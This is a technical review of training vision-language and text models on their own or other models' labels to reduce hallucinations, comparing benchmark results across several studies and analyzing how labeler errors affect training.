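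Both trained models also hallucinate less than the larger labeler, LLaVA-NeXT-34B, does when it writes descriptions itself. Yu and colleagues found an invented object in 12.6% of its answers on Object HalBench, and its trustworthiness win rate on RefoMB was 44.4%. A model can therefore become more reliable than its labeler, which makes sense if judging one claim is easier than writing a whole description. The larger labeler is still ahead in general ability. On MMStar, a set of 1,500 hard multiple-choice questions about pictures, it scored 51.6, while LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 30.3 before training and about 33 after training with either labeler.

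### The exception: MMHal-Bench

MMHal-Bench has 96 questions, so these percentages mean that the untrained model hallucinated in 49 answers, the self-labeled model in 43 and the model trained on the stronger labeler's labels in 30. The self-labeled model's improvement of six answers could easily be chance, but the improvement of 19 with the stronger labeler is less likely to be.

One possible reason for the gap is that a model can leave details out of a description, such as the number of chairs in a room, but not when someone asks about them. If LLaVA-1.5-7B can't count the chairs, it can't judge its own counts either, but a larger model may be able to. LLaVA-NeXT-34B hallucinated in 34.4% of its own answers on this benchmark, close to the 31.2% of the model trained on its labels. This explanation is an inference, because He and colleagues don't break down the two models' results by type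 of question.

In RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues report RefoMB results by skill for OmniLMM, the 12-billion-parameter model they trained on its own labels. On the larger part of the benchmark (261 instructions), its trustworthiness win rate rose from 54.1% to 65.6% for perceiving fine details and from 35.5% to 56.6% for reasoning about relations, but fell from 33.9% to 32.1% for reading text in pictures. The fall fits the idea that a model can't correct claims it can't check, though only 28 instructions concern reading. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which they trained with the 34B labeler, gained just 3.6 points on those 28, the equivalent of one instruction, so a stronger labeler may not have helped much with reading either.

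RefoMB also requires free-form answers, and self-labeling kept 83% of the gain there, so the open format alone can't explain the gap. The difference may come from how the benchmarks are graded. A model can improve its RefoMB score by making fewer mistakes, even if some remain, whereas on MMHal-Bench an answer with one hallucination counts the same as an answer with several.

There is also reason to doubt that the labeler caused most of the gap. He and colleagues repeated the training on the 34B model's labels with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. The resulting model hallucinated in 42.7% of its MMHal-Bench answers, only two answers fewer than the self-labeled model, and its AMBER accuracy was lower (80.0% against 81.7%). So changing the training technique, with the same labeler, removed most of the advantage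 on MMHal-Bench.

The untrained model's hallucination rate is also uncertain. For the same LLaVA-1.5-7B, He et al. report 51.0%, Lim et al. report 57% and Yu et al. report 63.5%. That range is almost as wide as the gap between the results of the two labelers. If the true starting rate were 63.5% and the two trained models' scores were right, self-labeling would have kept 58% of the gain instead of 31%.

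Methods with much stronger outside help have also done poorly on MMHal-Bench. In He and colleagues' comparison, a 13-billion-parameter model trained with HSA-DPO, which uses a hallucination detector built from GPT-4V's judgments, invented objects in only 5.3% of its descriptions but hallucinated in 48.0% of its MMHal-Bench answers. The rates were 12.2% and 51.0% for the model that Yu and colleagues trained on human corrections. Evidently a model can learn to describe pictures more carefully without getting much better at these questions, whoever supplies the labels. A stronger labeler probably does help with questions that a model can't sidestep, but a single run with each labeler doesn't show by how much.

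### A smaller model and a larger one

He and colleagues also tried self-labeling on a model they call Qwen-VL-2B, which is probably the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, since they cite the Qwen2-VL technical report. Self-labeling reduced the share of answers with an invented object from 42.4% to 19.5%. It also raised AMBER accuracy from 68.3% to 74.3% and lowered the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 47.9% to 43.8%, a difference of four answers.

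A comparison run trained the same model with a method called naive RLAIF, in which LLaVA-NeXT-34B ranks the small model's answers. This lowered the share of answers with an invented object only to 36.5%. The two runs differed in method as well as labeler. The self-labeled run scored claims within topics and rewrote the descriptions, while the other run only ranked existing answers. The better result from self-labeling therefore doesn't establish that a 2-billion-parameter model judges its own claims better than a model 17 times its size.

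Experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B show how much the method matters when the labeler stays the same. The table compares the available Object HalBench results. The LLaVA runs with the 34B labeler used 8,000 training examples, and the self-labeled LLaVA run used about 20,000.

| Reference model | Labeler | Ranking whole answers | Ranking answers by their claims | Full method with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
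| LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 25.5% | 9.7% | 5.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Itself | no result | no result | 5.8% |
| Qwen-VL-2B | LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 36.5% (type of ranking not specified) | no result | no result |
| Qwen-VL-2B | Itself | no result | no result | 19.5% |

With the 34B labeler, switching from ranking whole answers to the full method lowered LLaVA's rate by 19.6 points. The two Qwen runs differ by 17 points, so the method could account for the whole difference. To compare the labelers fairly, someone would have to run the full method on Qwen-VL-2B with the 34B model's labels.

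The result still shows that self-labeling can help a very small model, though it removed about half of the faulty answers, compared with nine tenths for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Worse labels may explain the difference, but so could weak writing, since the small model also wrote the candidates and the final descriptions.

Self-labeling also worked for a larger model. When Yu and colleagues trained OmniLMM on its own labels, the share of answers with an invented object fell from 19.4% to 4.5%. People also judged the model's answers to 146 prompts, 50 from Object HalBench and the 96 questions in MMHal-Bench. The share with a hallucination fell from 52.7% (77 answers) to 35.6% (52 answers), below GPT-4V's 45.9%. These human judgments are a useful addition because the other results here depend on automatic graders.

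The human judgments may hide the same weakness on open questions. By GPT-4's grading, the number of OmniLMM's MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination fell only from 35 to 31. If GPT-4's grades are roughly right, about 21 of the 25 answers that people found improved were descriptions.

Before training, OmniLMM answered 86.5% of AMBER's yes-or-no questions correctly, so its results don't show how well a weak model can judge itself. It scored higher than LLaVA-1.5-7B (73.5%) and LLaVA-NeXT-34B (81.4%), the "moderately capable" labeler, although people agreed with OmniLMM's preferences less often than with the 34B model's. The labeler also seems to have stayed the same through four rounds of training while the model writing the answers improved, so in the later rounds the original OmniLMM was judging answers from a better version of itself. Yu and colleagues did not train OmniLMM on the 34B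 model's labels, so we can't tell what share of a stronger labeler's gain it kept by using its own.

### What counts as "self"?

Lim and colleagues list the source of feedback for their method, AVES-DPO, as "Self", but the method does not use self-labeling. LLaVA-1.5 writes both answers in every preference pair, but other models decide what is wrong with those answers.

LLaVA-1.5, with 7 billion parameters, first describes a picture. A separate language tool turns the description into a list of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. Two object detectors, YOLO-World and Grounding DINO, then look for each object in the picture. If they disagree, two Qwen3-VL models with 30 and 32 billion parameters check the object, and it stays unresolved unless both give the same verdict. The Qwen3-VL models also check attributes and relations, and pick replacements for wrong ones from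 a fixed vocabulary, for example a different color. LLaVA-1.5 then rewrites its description to fix the errors and add further details. The new version goes through the same checks, and the researchers discard the example if LLaVA-1.5 fails three times.

AVES-DPO uses four outside models as the labeler, and some of its corrections also come from outside, so under the definitions used here it involves no self-labeling and is only partly self-correction. The two Qwen3-VL models are much newer than LLaVA-1.5. On a sample of 500 pairs, GPT-4o preferred the corrected description in 87.1% of comparisons and the original in 11.3%.

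The method lowered the share of descriptions with an invented object from 51.4% to 12.2% using only 5,200 pairs. When Lim and colleagues trained on the same number of pairs with GPT-4V as the writer, the share fell only to 38.4%. This is evidence that a model learns well from its own wording, but it doesn't show whether the model could have judged the claims.

AVES-DPO also shows that a small model often fails to correct its description even when it has a list of its errors, a problem that a better labeler can't solve. Lim and colleagues had models revise their descriptions using the outside models' findings, without any training. After revision, 40.2% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions still contained an invented object, compared with 25.4% for the 13-billion-parameter version. AVES-DPO catches such failures by checking the text again. He and colleagues describe no second check after rewriting,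 so a false claim could survive in a preferred description even if their labeler had ranked the claims correctly.

Other methods described as using a model's own feedback may also draw on outside sources. Lim and colleagues' comparison lists the feedback for LLaVA-RLHF as "Self-Reward", although Sun and colleagues had gathered 10,000 human comparisons for it. *VES-RFT* (2026) combines a signal from the model itself, based on how its output changes when the picture is missing, with an automatic check of the objects it mentions against the picture. This needs no human annotation during training, but the check is a second source of information about what the picture shows. A useful test for any "self" method is that nothing other than the reference model has access to the picture or the right answer. He and colleagues' self-labeled run passes this test because the helper model that may have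 split up the descriptions received only text.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer objects?

A model can also lower its hallucination rates on Object HalBench by mentioning fewer objects. If there is no fork in the picture, the description should not mention one, but the model may also leave out objects that are there.

AMBER measures coverage, the share of the annotated objects in a picture that a description mentions. LLaVA-1.5-7B's coverage fell from 50.5% to 40.8% after training with AVES-DPO. Lim and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. In the table, the share of faulty descriptions comes from Object HalBench and coverage from AMBER.

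| Training pairs | Descriptions with an invented object | Coverage of real objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 50.5% |
| 600 | 38.6% | 48.3% |
| 2,600 | 22.6% | 44.4% |
| 5,200 | 12.2% | 40.8% |
| 10,900 | 10.6% | 37.8% |

Doubling the data from 5,200 to 10,900 pairs hardly reduced hallucinations further, but coverage kept falling. An F1 score for objects, which penalizes both invented and missing objects, fell from 78.1 with 600 pairs to 65.3 with 10,900. Lim and colleagues recommend stopping at about 5,200 pairs.

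The model didn't drop objects at random. If it had, the share of its mentioned objects that were invented would have stayed the same, but on AMBER this share fell from 7.1% to 3.3%. Combining these figures with coverage gives a rough idea of the cost. For every 100 real objects in the pictures, the untrained model mentioned about 50 and added roughly 3.9 invented ones. The trained model mentioned about 41 and added 1.4. It therefore lost about four real objects for each invented one that it avoided. (The calculation treats averages over pictures as if they were totals, so it is only approximate.)

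Some loss of coverage may be hard to avoid when hallucinations fall this far. SENTINEL, another method whose feedback Lim and colleagues list as "Self", reached 12.6% on Object HalBench with coverage of 43.7%. Two methods that relied on GPT-4V, oDPO and mDPO, slightly increased coverage, to 53.4% and 52.4%, but 34% to 36% of their descriptions still had an invented object. They still did better on both measures than AVES-DPO did with 600 pairs. This suggests that a model can learn to avoid the mistakes that are easiest to fix without leaving out real objects, although the figures for those two methods come from other papers and the test conditions may differ.

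He and colleagues give no figures for length or coverage. Their two hallucination rates for Object HalBench do allow an estimate, because the average number of objects that a description names is

$$n = k\,\frac{R}{m}$$

Here *R* is the share of descriptions with an invented object, *m* is the share of all mentioned objects that are invented, and *k* is the average number of invented objects in the descriptions that have any. Suppose ten descriptions mention eight objects each, and three of the descriptions include one invented object. The formula then gives 1 × 30% / 3.75% = 8, the correct number of objects per description.

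For LLaVA-1.5-7B, *R*/*m* fell from about 2.13 (53.6/25.2) before training to 1.93 (5.8/3.0) with self-labeling and to 1.82 (4.0/2.2) with the 34B labeler. If *k* stayed the same, the descriptions named 9% fewer objects after self-labeling and 15% fewer with the stronger labeler. But *k* probably fell, since a model that seldom invents an object should seldom invent several at once. If it fell from 1.5 to 1.2, for example, the self-labeled model named 27% fewer objects. For comparison, *R*/*m* fell by 10% with AVES-DPO, where measured coverage fell by 19%. These estimates depend on a handful of faulty descriptions, so they suggest a drop but can't establish its size.

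The training data also suggest this. In all four example preference pairs in the later version of the paper, the preferred description is shorter than both the original and the rejected description built from the lowest-scoring claims. In one example, which shows a table with two pizzas, the preferred description leaves out the bowl and the two people mentioned in the original. Unlike Yu and colleagues, He and colleagues don't mention balancing the lengths within their pairs.

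Length alone wouldn't reveal the problem. In one published example, LLaVA-1.5-7B describes a man on a bicycle at night and mentions his black jacket, the buildings along the street, two traffic lights and a handbag. The trained model's description is almost as long but leaves out all four details and says more about mood, including "a sense of nostalgia or timelessness". LLaVA-1.5-7B may well have invented the traffic lights and the handbag, but probably not the jacket and the buildings, since LLaVA-NeXT-34B also mentions a dark jacket and a building. In the paper's only other example of this kind, the trained model's description is longer than the original and adds a row of trees, which LLaVA-NeXT-34B also mentions.

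Other scores show that the trained models didn't reduce hallucinations just by saying much less. The overall win rate on RefoMB, which takes helpfulness into account, rose from 12.1% to 30.3% with self-labeling and to 31.3% with the 34B labeler. The LLaVA-Bench score also rose with both and was 4.5 points higher with self-labeling, though that difference may be chance. A grader may not notice that a description omits one object, but it would probably give a lower score to a description that had lost most of its content.

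Training hardly changed LLaVA's ability to recognize objects, even though the model almost stopped inventing them in its descriptions. On POPE, which asks whether particular objects are in a picture and has equal numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers, LLaVA's F1 score was 85.9 before training, 86.1 after self-labeling and 86.2 with the stronger labeler. Training most likely taught the model to leave out objects that it could already identify as absent. That would also explain why self-labeling came so close to the larger labeler on Object HalBench, since the necessary knowledge was already in the model.

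The eight-point gain on AMBER's yes-or-no questions seems to contradict this, but the untrained model said "yes" too readily on AMBER, so it could have gained there just by saying "no" more often. The same change would help less on POPE's balanced questions. He and colleagues don't report how often the trained models said "no", so this explanation is a guess.

### Do the results carry over to newer models?

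The reference models in these experiments date from 2023 (LLaVA-1.5) and 2024 (OmniLMM and Qwen2-VL). Models have since improved a lot, and many now reason in writing before they answer, so they may already catch some of the mistakes that self-labeling would have corrected.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Chain*, tested RLAIF-V on five reasoning models from 2025 that accept pictures, each with about 7 billion parameters. They don't state which labeler they used, so this is a test of the general approach and not of self-labeling. The share of descriptions with an invented object changed little:

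| Model | Before training | After RLAIF-V |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 36.7% | 39.0% |
| Orsta-R1 | 40.7% | 39.7% |
| MM-Eureka | 44.0% | 41.3% |
| MM-R1 | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| ThinkLite | 41.7% | 40.3% |

The largest change across the 300 pictures was eight descriptions. Accuracy on AMBER changed by at most about half a point. When Yu and colleagues applied the same method to LLaVA-1.5-7B with the 34B labeler, the rate fell from 54.5% to 10.5%.

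Fang and colleagues used RLAIF-V as a baseline for their own method, and they may not have tuned it as carefully for these models as its inventors did for LLaVA. They argue that RLAIF-V fails because it ignores the written reasoning. In two of these models, when the reasoning mentioned something that wasn't in the picture, the final answer usually contained a hallucination too.

The paper's own method, C3PO, therefore trains on corrected reasoning as well as on answers. The corrections come from a Qwen3-VL model with 30 billion parameters, which is given the picture and a reference answer. Even with this help, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell by only 1.7 to 5.4 percentage points, so a weak labeler is unlikely to be the only reason for the small gains on these models. However, the comparison with LLaVA is not entirely fair to C3PO, because C3PO also made the descriptions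 more detailed, and a model that mentions more objects has more chances to invent one.

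## Does self-labeling work for facts when there is no image to check?

When a model judges a claim about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, it has no image to check, so it must rely on the same parameters that produced the claim. Self-labeling can therefore help only if those parameters hold information that the first answer didn't reflect, as with partly learned facts. Training a model on its own judgments of facts does reduce false claims, but usually by less than training on labels checked against documents, and part of the reduction comes from the model making fewer claims.

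A model can give two kinds of signal about a fact without outside help. It can estimate the probability that a claim is true, or it can answer the same question many times so that a program can count how often the answers agree.

### A probability that the claim is true

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested the first signal on models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, then received the question again with its own answer and had to choose between "True" and "False". The score, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "True". The yes-or-no score from He and colleagues works in much the same way, except that their labeler also gets an image.

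With 20 worked examples in the prompt, the largest model's scores were fairly well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers it rated 70% likely to be true were true. Without examples, calibration was poor and most scores were close to 50%. But the examples mainly improved calibration, which preference pairs don't need. They did less to help the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

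Models of every size were better at judging answers written by smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the line between what it judges true and false. Models judged short answers better when they first saw five of their own answers to the same question. In one example, the prompt lists Monroe, Jefferson (twice), Adams and Washington as possible answers for the third US president before asking whether Monroe is right. The labeler used by He and colleagues scores each candidate separately, so it doesn't get this help.

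### The same question ten times

The second signal needs a way to tell whether two differently worded answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of the answers falls into group *i*, the semantic entropy of the question is

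$$\text{SE} = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing, and it grows as they spread over more groups. Suppose a model answers three questions ten times each, with these invented counts:

| Question | Answers | Semantic entropy | Is the most common answer true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which country's national music is fado? | Portugal 10 | 0 | Yes |
| Which mutation does the cancer drug sotorasib target? | KRAS G12C 4, G12D 3, G12V 2, G12R 1 | 1.28 | Yes |
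| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney 9, Canberra 1 | 0.33 | No |

The entropy correctly flags the second question as doubtful, but it makes the third look nearly as safe as the first. It is also measured for the whole question, so a labeler that has to choose between rival answers needs each answer's share. For the drug, G12C has the largest share and is correct, even though most of the model's answers were wrong. For Australia, Sydney leads by nine to one, and DPO would then make the true answer even rarer. Asking a hundred times instead of ten wouldn't help, because the mistake is systematic.

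*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) goes further by using low semantic entropy as the training goal itself for reasoning tasks. On the Australian question, the easiest way for a model to reach that goal would be to stop answering Canberra.

Farquhar and colleagues say their method targets arbitrary errors, which change with the random seed, and doesn't detect falsehoods that a model has learned and repeats. Arbitrary errors seem to be common. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored a random right answer better than a random wrong one 79% of the time. P(True) did so 70% of the time, even though it was given solved examples. Semantic entropy's advantage may shrink in larger models, because its own performance was about the same from 7 to 70 billion parameters while P(True) improved with model size.

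The 79% comes from comparing answers to different questions, so it is not the accuracy of a preference label, which compares two answers to the same question. A model can be good at telling which questions it finds hard and still be unable to tell which of two answers to a hard question is right.

### Two early training experiments

The most direct comparison of the two sources of labels comes from *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models to write short biographies and answer medical questions. For each of 296 people, a model wrote ten biographies, and for each of 150 medical conditions it wrote six answers to each of six questions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 split the texts into claims. The researchers then labeled the same kind of data using each source and trained on both sets with DPO.

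For the external labels, a small fact-checking model compared each claim with Wikipedia, and the text with the larger share of supported claims became the preferred one. For the self-derived labels, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama-1 answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group. The table shows the percentage of claims that were correct on new people and conditions:

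| Model and task | Before DPO | Self-derived labels | Wikipedia labels | Share of the Wikipedia gain that self-derived labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 56.8% | 78.3% | 81.2% | 88% |
| Llama-1, medical questions | 63.0% | 64.2% | 70.7% | 16% |
| Llama-2, biographies | 70.1% | 84.6% | 89.5% | 75% |
| Llama-2, medical questions | 63.5% | 70.4% | 78.3% | 47% |

The percentages for biographies don't show that only Wikipedia labels increased the number of true claims, for Llama-1 and Llama-2 alike. With Llama-1, self-derived labels cut false claims per biography from 12.2 to 2.9, but also cut true claims from 13.8 to 10.6. Wikipedia labels cut false claims to 3.8 and raised true claims to 14.8. With Llama-2, the two kinds of label removed equally many false claims.

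The scoring method may be part of the reason. Suppose a biography calls Yo-Yo Ma a flutist, and 18 of the 20 new answers name the cello. The largest group holds 90% of the answers, so as the paper describes the method, the false claim about the flute gets a score of 0.9. Counting only the answers that agree with the claim would have given it 0.1 at most. The score therefore measures how consistently the model answers questions on a subject, whatever the biography claimed about it. Biographies that keep to familiar subjects score higher, and they may well contain less detail.

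The comparison in the table is inexact for several reasons. The Wikipedia-based procedure also graded the results, which favors the model trained on its labels. Human raters confirmed that model's improvement but didn't check the other model's. The 20 answers came from Llama-1 even when the model being trained was Llama-2, so only the Llama-1 rows are strictly self-labeling. When Tian and colleagues varied how they grouped the answers and calculated the score, accuracy on biographies ranged from 77.8% to 84.0%, a wider range than the gap between the two label sources. The weak result for Llama-1 on medical questions is harder to attribute to these details, since false claims rose slightly, from 6.3 to 6.9 per answer.

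*Self-Alignment for Factuality* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used P(True) instead of repeated answers. The model scored each claim in its own texts, and the researchers used the average scores to choose which texts DPO should prefer. Because the untrained model's scores were overconfident, they also built a second labeler by training the model to judge answers to about 82,000 questions from Wikipedia and a public test collection. That training relied on the right answers, so the second labeler isn't purely self-derived, but it labels new text without outside sources.

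| Labels for DPO | Llama-1: correct claims in biographies | Llama-2: correct claims in biographies | Llama-2: true answers on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 40.5% | 50.4% |
| The model's own P(True) | 31.3% | 42.7% | 44.5% |
| P(True) after training on right answers | 38.3% | 46.5% | 55.1% |

The untrained labeler brought only small gains on biographies. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it made Llama-2 less truthful. Labels based on agreement between answers lowered its share of true answers by about as much, to between 44% and 45%. The share may have dropped partly because the trained models answered more questions, since this test counts a non-answer as true. Llama-1, which started at 30.4% true answers, became more truthful with all of these labels.

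Zhang and colleagues also tested the labelers directly, on pairs of right and wrong answers from multiple-choice tests. Llama-2's own P(True) was higher for the right answer 80% of the time on common-sense questions, but only 53% of the time on medical exam questions and 51% on TruthfulQA. Guessing would give 50%. Training on right answers raised the medical and TruthfulQA figures to about 60%. Llama-2's own labels were therefore nearly useless for misconceptions and medicine, which fits the weak medical result for Llama-1 in the older experiment.

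### Reading the verdict from inside the model

More recent work draws the judgment from a model's internal activity. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. Probes are small classifiers that take as input the numbers inside a network as it processes text. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answers, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be false. When that estimate is high, the model has to decide whether to keep, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes grade the result, and reinforcement learning trains the model to get higher grades.

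The grading probes read a frozen copy of the original model. This makes it harder for the model in training to get good grades by changing its internal activity instead of its text.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but the trained model without the probes hallucinated only 10% less than the original. Of the other 48 points, 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The trained model made about as many claims as the original (63.4 per answer against 63.6), so it didn't improve by saying less, as the Llama-1 model with self-derived labels did.

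Prasad and colleagues also compared the probes with the model's own written judgments. They had the original Gemma generate 256 responses to each hallucination, then picked the best using either the probes or Gemma's own grades from 1 to 10. The responses picked by the probes resolved the hallucination nearly 15 percentage points more often than those picked by Gemma's grades. They conclude that the model represents a good ranking internally but can't express it in writing.

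That may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. The probes were trained on judgments from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model with web search, while Gemma graded its own responses without such training. Some of the 15 points could therefore come from training on Gemini's judgments, just as right answers improved Zhang and colleagues' labeler. Gemini also graded the final results, although the researchers checked many of its judgments by hand.

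The method is best seen as self-labeling with outside instruction, because Gemini is used to train the probes to read Gemma, but the information about each new claim then comes from Gemma itself. The researchers spent about $3,800 on rewards for the first 300 training steps and estimate that using Gemini with search throughout would have cost about $344,000.

### Labels from documents and from other models

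The alternative is to give the labeler evidence to check answers against. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, collected web pages for each training question in advance. The labeler, a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3, compared each answer with the most relevant passages. The answer earned a reward of 1 if the labeler found no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

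The models in training were Qwen3 versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so this labeler is moderately capable and has documents instead of an image. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, and the share of short questions it answered wrongly fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. Unlike He and colleagues' labeler, this one judges a whole answer at once, but its task is easier than grading the answer because one contradiction is enough to decide the label.

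The training method also mattered in this experiment. DPO on answers collected once at the start, with labels that were also checked against documents, reduced false claims in long answers only to 53.4%. Reinforcement learning with a similar claim-by-claim check reduced them to 40.6%. Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning's use of fresh answers, since a fixed dataset doesn't keep up with the model as it changes. Better labels therefore don't account for all of the larger gains of recent retrieval-based methods over the early self-labeling experiments.

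They also tried a reward from a language model that had no documents to check against, and false claims rose to 65.4%. This is weak evidence about self-labeling, because that judge rated overall quality and gave little weight to factual accuracy. When they corrected a factual error in one answer, its rating on a scale of 0 to 10 rose by 0.1.

Checking answers against documents is slow. According to *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), one widely used procedure can take several minutes per answer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searching during training by preparing a checklist of verified facts that the base model can already express. Retrieval-based rewards have nonetheless become a standard baseline, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its method against two of them.

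A third option is to have another model label the answers, also without documents. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) does this in a method called F-DPO. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini marks every answer in an existing preference dataset as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the method swaps them. It also subtracts a constant inside the DPO loss for pairs that differ in factuality, so these pairs keep influencing training until the model strongly favors the factual answer.

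F-DPO produced fewer hallucinations than ordinary DPO in all seven open models, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate was 42.4% before training, 30.2% after ordinary DPO and 8.4% after F-DPO. Gemma-2-2B's rate rose from 9.8% before training to 11.6% after F-DPO, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent across all models.

GPT-4o-mini also graded these results, and Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss falsehoods the models had learned from its labels. On a sample of answers, they found a correlation of 0.8 between its grades and people's. A multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which needs no grader, offers some independent support. On that test, their method raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%. The paper doesn't test whether the models could have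 supplied the labels themselves, so it can't show what GPT-4o-mini added.

### Leaving a claim out

A labeler that can't find the true answer may still detect that the model's answers are unreliable. In the sotorasib example, the ten answers disagree so much that the best training target might be "I don't know". Choosing that target is easier than correcting the answer, but it requires a different skill from ranking claims. A labeler can rank two claims by judging which is more likely to be true, but to decide whether to keep a single claim, it needs a calibrated probability that the claim is true.

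Suppose a true claim is worth *v* to the reader and a false one costs *c*. A claim with probability *p* of being true is worth stating if *pv* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means

$$p > \frac{c}{v + c}$$

If a false claim does three times as much harm as a true one does good, the model should leave out any claim with less than a 75% chance of being true. An overconfident labeler that assigns 90% to claims that are true 60% of the time would keep them all, even if it ranked claims perfectly by how likely they are to be true. Calibration therefore matters more here than it does for preference pairs. Offering the model "none of the above" isn't a reliable substitute, because Kadavath and colleagues found that even their largest model chose it too rarely.

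*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) compares self-derived and external labels for teaching a model to abstain. The researchers had Llama-3-8B answer each training question ten times. If the semantic entropy of the answers was above a threshold, they trained the model to say it didn't know. Otherwise, they trained it to give its usual answer. The method using external labels, R-Tuning, made the same decision by checking one answer against the known correct answer.

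Their measure of success penalizes both wrong answers and missing right ones. With *I* wrong and *C* right answers to *D* questions, it is

$$\text{AED} = \sqrt{\frac{I^2 + (D - C)^2}{2D^2}}$$

and lower is better. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong scores 0.40. If it then declines 20 of the questions it would have got wrong and 4 it would have got right, it scores 0.34.

| Test questions from the same sources as the training data | Full-sentence answers | Short answers |
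|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.380 | 0.467 |
| Labels from right answers (R-Tuning) | 0.399 | 0.469 |
| Semantic entropy, small model groups the answers | 0.411 | 0.427 |
| Semantic entropy, 70B model groups the answers | 0.364 | 0.428 |

The self-derived signal did better than the right answers in three of the four comparisons. One explanation is that R-Tuning looks at a single answer, so a lucky guess teaches the model to keep guessing, while semantic entropy compares ten answers, which can show that the model was guessing. But Tjandra and colleagues used right answers to choose the best of nine thresholds for the semantic entropy runs, which gave those runs an advantage. For full-sentence answers, the method also needed a 70-billion-parameter model to decide which answers meant the same thing. When a small model did this instead, the results were worse after training than before.

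Abstaining doesn't solve the problem of repeated falsehoods. Of the nine thresholds, only the strictest would flag a model that answers "Sydney" nine times out of ten, and none would flag one that always does.

The retrieval-checked reward also teaches models to abstain, because "I don't know" contradicts no document and earns the full reward. After training, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Its reported rates imply that wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of all questions, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When it had to answer every question, it was as accurate as before training, so it had learned when to abstain rather than learning new facts.

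Under this reward, a model could score perfectly by never answering. The penalty for moving away from the reference model prevents this, and when the researchers made it too weak, the answers became short and uninformative. With a suitable penalty, most of what the model left out was false. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

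A model's own signals can also be used to retract, correct or flag a doubtful claim, rather than only to keep or omit it. Prasad and colleagues expected retractions to be easier to learn than corrections, because retracting a claim only requires identifying it as doubtful. Their probes detected 56% of the hallucinations in the trained model's answers. Of those, the model properly retracted 36%, replaced 22% with something true and mishandled the rest. *LoVeC* (2025) trains models to attach a confidence score to each statement and rewards scores that match the facts. The reader then sees the doubtful claim with a warning, but a model that is confident in a falsehood will give it a high score unless the training data happens to correct the error.

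## How do the labeler's errors limit the corrections that follow?

A labeler can make two kinds of mistake: it can accept a false claim or reject a true one. Suppose that 60% of a model's candidates are true and that the labeler accepts 90% of the true ones. The benefit then depends on how many false claims it also accepts. The last column covers pairs with one true and one false claim, when the labeler accepts one and rejects the other:

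| False claims accepted | True claims among those accepted | Correct labels among such pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87% | 97% |
| 60% | 69% | 86% |
| 90% | 60% | 50% |

Out of 100 candidate claims, this labeler accepts 54 of the 60 true ones. In the first row it also accepts 8 of the 40 false ones, so 54 of the 62 accepted claims (87%) are true. In the last row it accepts 36 false ones, so 60% of the accepted claims are true, the same share as without a labeler. Testing this last labeler only on true claims would miss the problem, because it accepts 90% of them.

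The same arithmetic is simpler in odds. If *a* is the share of true claims that the labeler accepts and *b* the share of false ones, filtering multiplies the odds that a claim is true by *a*/*b*:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

In the first row, the odds that a claim is true rise from 1.5 to 6.75 once the labeler accepts it. If the labeler accepted every true claim instead of 90% of them, the share of accepted claims that are true would rise only from 87% to 88%. If it accepted 10% of false claims instead of 20%, that share would rise to 93%. A developer with limited time should therefore work on reducing the number of false claims the labeler accepts.

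Labeling errors do less harm with pairs than with filtering. The labeler mislabels a pair of one true and one false claim only if it is wrong about both. If its two verdicts are independent, the labeler in the first row is wrong about both claims in 2% of such pairs and right about both in 72%. In the other 26%, it accepts or rejects both claims, so it gives no label. In the second row, 86% of the labels are still correct, but the labeler labels only 42% of the pairs.

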